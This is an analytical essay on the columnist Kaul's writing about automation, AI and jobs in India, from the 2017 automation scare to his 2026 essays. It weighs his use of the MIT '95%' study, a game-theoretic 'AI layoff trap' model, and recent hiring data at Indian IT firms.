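These columns were a small part of his writing on the jobs shortage. In December 2015 he wrote about 2.3 million people applying for 368 jobs as peons, or office attendants, in the state of Uttar Pradesh. In *Will Construction Sector Create Jobs that India Badly Needs?* (2016), he asked where the million people joining the workforce each month would find work. He saw automation as one more reason why a growing economy was creating so few jobs. In *Women Are Bearing the Brunt of India’s Unemployment Problem* (March 2021), he recalled that he had begun writing about unemployment "more than half a decade back", before it was fashionable.

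### The automation scare of 2017

By mid-2017, others were also writing about jobs and technology. In *Here come the job killers!*, Singh (2017) described a Raymond factory where a supervisor could check every loom from a computer screen. That June, Business Today ran a cover story on how many Indian jobs technology might destroy.

The IT services industry employed nearly four million people and was cutting staff. According to MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017), Mint calculated that the seven largest companies would lay off at least 56,000 people that year. Sikka said in March that unless the industry adapted, AI would replace 60 to 70% of its existing jobs within ten years. HfS Research, which studies the industry, had forecast a net loss of 480,000 jobs by 2021. In January Kaul had given the HfS figure as 640,000, which probably doesn't subtract the new jobs the firm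 expected.

Pankaj Bansal, who ran a recruitment company, described a similar pattern to Kaul. He told MIT Technology Review that automation had affected hiring more than layoffs, and he thought hiring had dropped from 400,000 a year to between 140,000 and 160,000. The industry's trade body disagreed and expected another 2.5 million to three million jobs by 2025.

Automation may not have caused most of the layoffs. The sociologist Devika Narayan suspected that overstaffed companies were using automation as an excuse to cut staff while American clients were nervous about sending work abroad. Infosys said it had moved its 11,000 "released" employees to other work.

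Companies could also push people out more quietly than Kaul acknowledged in his column. Tech Mahindra's human resources department phoned engineer K.S. Sunil Kumar two days after his promotion and asked him to resign. Still, 56,000 layoffs would be only about 1.4% of the industry's workforce, so Kaul was right to pay more attention to hiring.

### From 2018 to 2025

Automation mostly dropped out of Kaul's columns after October 2017, though he kept writing about jobs. In *India’s Demographic Dividend is Collapsing*, Kaul (2018) admitted, "Sometimes we get accused of being a stuck like a broken record". That March, 15 million people had reportedly applied for 90,000 railway jobs. When Kaul returned to the story in April, in *Why Indians Love Govt Jobs*, the number had passed 28 million. He attributed the demand for these jobs to a lack of year-round work, low pay outside government and companies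 scrapping investment projects, without mentioning robots.

In March 2021, Kaul mentioned machines in one sentence while writing about the fall in the share of Indians over 15 who had a job or were looking for one, from 48.5% in May 2016 to 40.5%. He mainly blamed weak investment, the government's sudden withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016 and the new goods and services tax of 2017. The tax had driven many informal firms out of business, and he suggested that this led to job losses because formal firms are "more mechanised" and employ fewer people.

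In December 2025 the articles listed under his name at Newslaundry covered subjects such as the rupee, property and air pollution, and none had AI in its title. He returned to AI the following spring with a two-part essay there. The first part, *The hype around AI is a trillion-dollar lie* (Kaul, 2026), began with the people promoting the technology. The second, *Will AI destroy jobs?* (Kaul, 2026), came three days later and turned to the workers being told to reskill, including call-centre agents and junior software engineers.

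## What does he say AI will do to jobs and to India's IT companies?

Kaul expects AI to destroy jobs gradually, starting with the work that companies used to give to new graduates. He argued this in the two Newslaundry essays of 30 March and 2 April 2026, and again on 14 April in an interview, Newslaundry's *AI's 'magical' future*. On 3 June, in *AI Doesn't Take Toilet Breaks, It Doesn't Spend Money Either*, Kaul (2026) warned that companies that replace their workers may be getting rid of customers too. Hiring at India's IT companies has fallen much as he forecast in 2017, though AI probably explains only part of the fall.

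### Why he expects AI to spread slowly

Kaul starts from Amara's law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He admits that nobody has defined how long the short run or the long run is, so the law is hard to test, but he also gives historical examples, which are more useful.

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769. The engineer John Smeaton examined it and thought that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to build it precisely enough. In 1800 British factories still used three times as much water power as coal power, and the engine's main boost to productivity came about eight decades after its invention. Tractors spread slowly because farm labour was cheap, and in 1921 American farms had 17 million horses and only 246,139 tractors. Desktop computers began to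 raise productivity in the 1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around them.

Kaul borrows a distinction between a technology's advance and its adoption from Richard Susskind, who writes about AI and the professions. AI has advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that models were improving rapidly on tests that consisted mostly of software tasks.

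This weakens the comparison with steam, because Watt's machine needed decades of improvement, but it doesn't show how soon a bank will trust AI to change its payment system. Still, Kaul's forecast that the effects on jobs will stay gradual "possibly till the end of this decade" looks more likely to be wrong if the software keeps improving this fast.

Kaul doesn't discuss the tractor example's awkward implication for India. Cheap labour delays the adoption of machines only while they cost more than workers. An Indian fresher's pay of about ₹336,000 a year is low by American standards, but AI that can do routine coding may cost even less.

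Companies are spending more on AI, and the consultancy BCG expected that spending to rise from 0.8% of their revenue to about 1.7% in 2026. Kaul's main explanation is that a chief executive is more likely to lose the job by holding back while rivals succeed than by spending like everyone else and failing. He compares these executives to fund managers who buy an overpriced share because other managers own it. He adds that AI helps employers in pay negotiations even when it works badly, because the possibility of a cheap replacement holds wages down. These motives are plausible, but a chief executive who expected AI to be profitable would spend the money too.

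### The claim that 95% of companies got no return

Kaul's best-known evidence for poor returns comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It estimated company spending on generative AI at $30 billion to $40 billion and reported that 95% of organisations were getting nothing back. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, who are not a random sample of managers.

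The 95% figure also includes companies that never piloted a custom AI tool, so it isn't the share that tried AI and failed. The podcaster Robert Wiblin points out that 80% of the surveyed companies never ran such a pilot. A quarter of the other 20% reported success, which is 5% of all the companies surveyed. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, adds that the researchers watched for only six months, and that 40% of companies successfully deployed general tools such as ChatGPT in that time.

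BigDATAwire criticises the report for not explaining how it calculated its headline number, and for counting a pilot as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained gain in profit. Wiblin also says everyone who wrote the report was developing or selling the kind of AI agent technology it recommends.

Kaul uses the 95% figure in both essays without these qualifications. The first essay also cites better evidence, Gartner research reported by Forbes in February 2026, which found that one in five AI investments produces a measurable return and one in 50 produces "transformational value". That still supports his view that most early spending disappoints. But neither set of findings is much help in judging a fresher's prospects, because a junior programmer can lose work to an ordinary coding assistant that a count of custom projects leaves out.

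### Jobs that come back late, or for other people

Kaul accepts that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. Cars put carriage drivers and horse breeders out of work but needed factory workers, drivers and roads. However, he told Newslaundry that the new jobs don't go to the "same people who are losing their jobs", and that he didn't know whether those jobs would arrive while the old ones were disappearing.

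Kaul's main evidence is the Industrial Revolution. He quotes the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who write that the real wages of British blue-collar workers almost halved between 1755 and 1802 and did not return to their 1755 level until 1820. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson estimate that working hours rose from about 2,760 a year in the mid-eighteenth century to 3,115 in 1800 and 3,366 three decades later, an increase of more than 11 hours a week. Kaul says machines at first replaced spinners and weavers, and prosperity spread only when railways and other industries created work that needed people.

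Machines can't have caused all of that fall in wages. The fall began 14 years before Watt's patent, and 1802 was an unusually bad year. Wars, poor harvests and a growing population also hurt British workers. Fortune (2026) describes a milder version of this history, the "Engels' pause", in which British output per person rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated. Even in that version, workers waited decades to share in the gains.

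Kaul finds a more recent example in the United States, where workers' share of national income fell from 65% at the end of the 1970s to 57% in 2023. He attributes the fall partly to the automation of routine middle-income jobs, and he sees little pressure on today's chief executives to create new jobs.

He is equally sceptical about reskilling, the usual advice to people whose jobs are at risk. Training takes time and money, and few lorry drivers in their fifties will become software engineers. Nobody knows which new jobs will appear. A student can train only for what AI can't do today, and AI may be able to do it before the course ends. This is a good argument against promising that a short course will save a career, but a weaker one against training in general, since people could prepare for work such as nursing, where software is only part of the job.

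Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, gives a reason to expect that people will still have work. Suppose AI is 100 times better than a person at coding and ten times better at in-person care. For each unit of care it provides, the AI gives up ten units of coding, while a person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense to leave care to people, even though the AI is better at both. Albrecht, an economist, admits that wages may fall, so the argument counters the fear that work will run out but is little help to a software graduate who would have to become a carer on lower pay.

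Job losses so far seem concentrated among young workers. Kaul cites three Stanford researchers who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026) reported in September that AI's first effects on employment looked positive. Both findings can be true if the growth is elsewhere or goes to older workers. In April, Kaul had said that he saw fewer entry-level openings rather than a wave of sackings. He differs from those the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "the alarmed", who expect demand for labour to collapse across much of the economy within a few years.

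He still accepts, as he did in 2017, that machines could make up for a shortage of workers in ageing countries, though only in the very long run. China's population, for example, may halve to 700 million by 2100. India still has more young people than jobs, so it would benefit much less.

### What happens if every firm cuts staff

In June Kaul turned to a question he had left open in 2017, which was who would buy the products of automated companies. He called the problem a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is good for one firm is good for all firms. He took the argument from *The AI Layoff Trap*, a mathematical model by two American academics (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026).

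The model assumes that AI does a task more cheaply than a worker and that laid-off workers don't fully replace their lost income. Workers spend part of their pay on the firms' products, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on them. Because many firms share the same customers, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost spending.

In a simple example, ten firms each decide whether to replace one worker with AI. Each layoff saves the firm 100 in wages but costs it 40 in AI, a net saving of 60. It also reduces spending at the ten firms by 80, or 8 each. If lost sales count as lost profit, a firm acting alone gains 60 minus 8, or 52. If all ten act, each saves 60 but loses 80, and ends up 20 worse off.

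| Change in one firm's profit | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its worker | 0 | −72 |
| It replaces its worker | +52 | −20 |

Replacing the worker leaves the firm 52 better off in both columns. All ten firms therefore do it, although all would be richer if none did. This isn't strictly a fallacy, because nobody in the model has made a mistake. Kaul complains that firms aren't asking where their customers will come from, but the firms in the model know the answer and each still does better by replacing its worker.

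Most of the usual remedies don't change the firm's choice. A universal basic income gives people money to spend, but a firm that automates alone still gains 52. A tax on profits reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion, so the firm still prefers to automate. Retraining reduces the problem if it gets people back into paid work. A voluntary agreement fails because each firm gains by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the harm done to rivals, which is 72 in the example. The firm's gain of 52 then becomes a loss of 20, so it keeps the worker. Kaul's column doesn't mention this remedy, although he had supported Bill Gates's robot tax in 2017.

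The result depends heavily on the numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a worker who earns 100 is replaced by AI that costs 30, and spending falls by only 35. If every firm replaced one worker, each would gain 35. Once the model includes the rising cost of fitting AI into harder tasks, firms would still automate at about twice the rate that would maximise their combined profit, but they wouldn't ruin each other. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also accept that firms would automate too little if laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs. They present the trap as a weakness in the economy that could cause trouble and don't claim that it already has.

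Economists had raised broader objections a month earlier, in reply to a widely read scenario from Citrini Research about an AI-driven crash in 2028. Albrecht argued that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If it goes to the owners of AI, they spend it or invest it, for instance in data centres. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) makes the related point that AI companies can't earn billions unless people can afford what AI produces, so prices must fall. Both are right that the money doesn't vanish. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include owners' spending in an extension of their model, and it shrinks the problem. Owners would have to spend half of their extra income on the firms' products to remove the problem in the second illustration, and even spending all of it wouldn't be enough in the ten-firm example.

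Falling prices may also come too late to prevent a recession. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and rich owners save more. Automation moves income to the owners, consumption drops, and firms that expect weak sales invest less. A central bank can turn this slump into a boom by keeping interest rates low enough for full employment. It may have to accept higher inflation at first, and later it may be unable to cut rates far enough, so Fornaro and Wolf also suggest employment subsidies. They don't predict a slump, but their work is a better guide than Kaul's column to whether one would happen. Kaul would probably dislike the low interest rates, because his three books on money blame them for financial bubbles.

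### Bengaluru, Pune and Hyderabad

Kaul applies the argument to three cities whose economies, he says, have depended on what IT employees spend. The model fits this case badly because it describes firms that sell to their own workers, while India's IT companies sell mainly to businesses abroad.

If the ten firms in the example were exporters, each would keep its full saving of 60 no matter how many others also laid off workers. The 80 in spending lost with each layoff would hit landlords, restaurants, shops and car dealers instead. Ten layoffs would add 600 to the exporters' profits and take 800 from the city's other businesses. Because their own sales wouldn't fall, the exporters would not be in a trap and would have even less reason to stop. Kaul partly concedes this when he writes that workers are customers who buy from companies, "though not necessarily from the same ones".

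The exporters may not keep the 60 either, because foreign clients know that AI makes the work cheaper and can demand a lower price. If the clients got the whole saving, the city would lose 100 in wages, and the gains would go to the clients and the AI supplier. An Indian tax on automation wouldn't help much, because clients could take the work to another country. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn of the same problem with any tax that one country adopts alone.

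Kaul gives no figures for how much of each city's spending comes from IT staff, but a rough calculation suggests that the first effect would be slower growth. He reports that yearly recruitment has dropped by about 260,000 people, which at starting pay of ₹336,000 amounts to roughly ₹87 billion a year in wages. The industry already had nearly four million employees in 2017, and their pay would come to more than ₹1.3 trillion a year even if they all earned only starting pay. One year of lower recruitment wouldn't badly damage a city's economy, but several in a row would mean many fewer new tenants and first-time buyers.

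### What has happened to hiring

Recent figures mostly support the first half of Kaul's 2017 forecast, which was that big IT companies would recruit less but avoid mass sackings. The technology sector hired about 380,000 freshers in 2021–22 and 120,000 in 2024–25, a fall of 68%, according to staffing-firm data he takes from The Economic Times. At Infosys, the share of employees under 30 dropped from 60% to 51% between 2021–22 and 2025–26. The five largest IT companies together employ about 1.5 million people. They added just 2,505 in 2025, after losing nearly as many in 2024.

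The starting year makes the fall look worse than it was, because IT companies hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, when clients rushed to move their business online. Demand then weakened as clients in America and Europe cut back. In 2017 the recruiter Pankaj Bansal put the industry's hiring at between 140,000 and 160,000. If his count is comparable, recruitment was nearly as low five years before ChatGPT came out. Kaul's forecast also did not include the hiring boom in between.

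Hiring also depends on how many people resign. A company with 100,000 employees has to hire 20,000 people a year to stay the same size if 20% of them leave, but only 12,000 if 12% leave. Its hiring falls by 40% even though the number of jobs hasn't changed. IT staff changed jobs very often in 2021–22 and less often afterwards, so some of the drop in hiring had nothing to do with AI.

AI has probably had some effect. Kaul cites a report by the Confederation of Indian Industry and the consultancy EY, which says that technology services firms have already cut 20 to 25% of entry-level roles through automation and AI. One large company reduced entry-level recruitment by nearly 30% and increased mid-career hiring by 20%. EY isn't neutral, because it advises companies on AI, but even its estimate is far smaller than the 68% fall in recruitment. Kaul also cites Reliance Industries, which may have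 hired 90,000 fewer people in 2025–26 than the year before, but this is weak evidence because Reliance is a conglomerate with a huge chain of shops, and its hiring depends on much besides software.

TCS, the industry's largest employer, is the main exception to the second half of Kaul's forecast. In July 2025 it said it would cut about 2% of its workforce, or some 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason. By the end of the year TCS had about 25,000 fewer employees than 12 months earlier, counting people who left and weren't replaced. Infosys added nearly 14,000 over the same period and Wipro about 9,000, so the total for the five companies hardly moved, and Kaul was right about the industry as a whole.

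India's parliamentary standing committee on IT stated that AI "is not leading to any job losses", according to The Pioneer's *Worried about AI jobs paradox?*. That is hard to reconcile with the CII and EY report. *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), from Ashoka University's policy centre, ICPP, is more convincing. It points to a shortage of middle-skill jobs for educated young people, which Kaul was writing about long before generative AI.

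The industry's reply is that jobs will change. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't expect productivity gains to affect headcount immediately. He pointed to the millennium bug, the feared computer failure at the start of 2000. Technology spending kept rising after the date passed, though people had expected it to drop. This precedent is less reassuring about demand for engineers than about demand for technology, because fixing the bug took many engineers, while AI does some of their work.

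Consultants call the new staffing pattern a "diamond", with few juniors and many mid-level staff. Kaul doubts it can last, because juniors learn judgement by doing routine work, and a company that stops hiring them will eventually run short of experienced people. This is a better example of the fallacy of composition than his point about customers, because it affects exporters directly. Any one company can hire experienced engineers from a rival, but companies can't all do so for long if none of them trains freshers.
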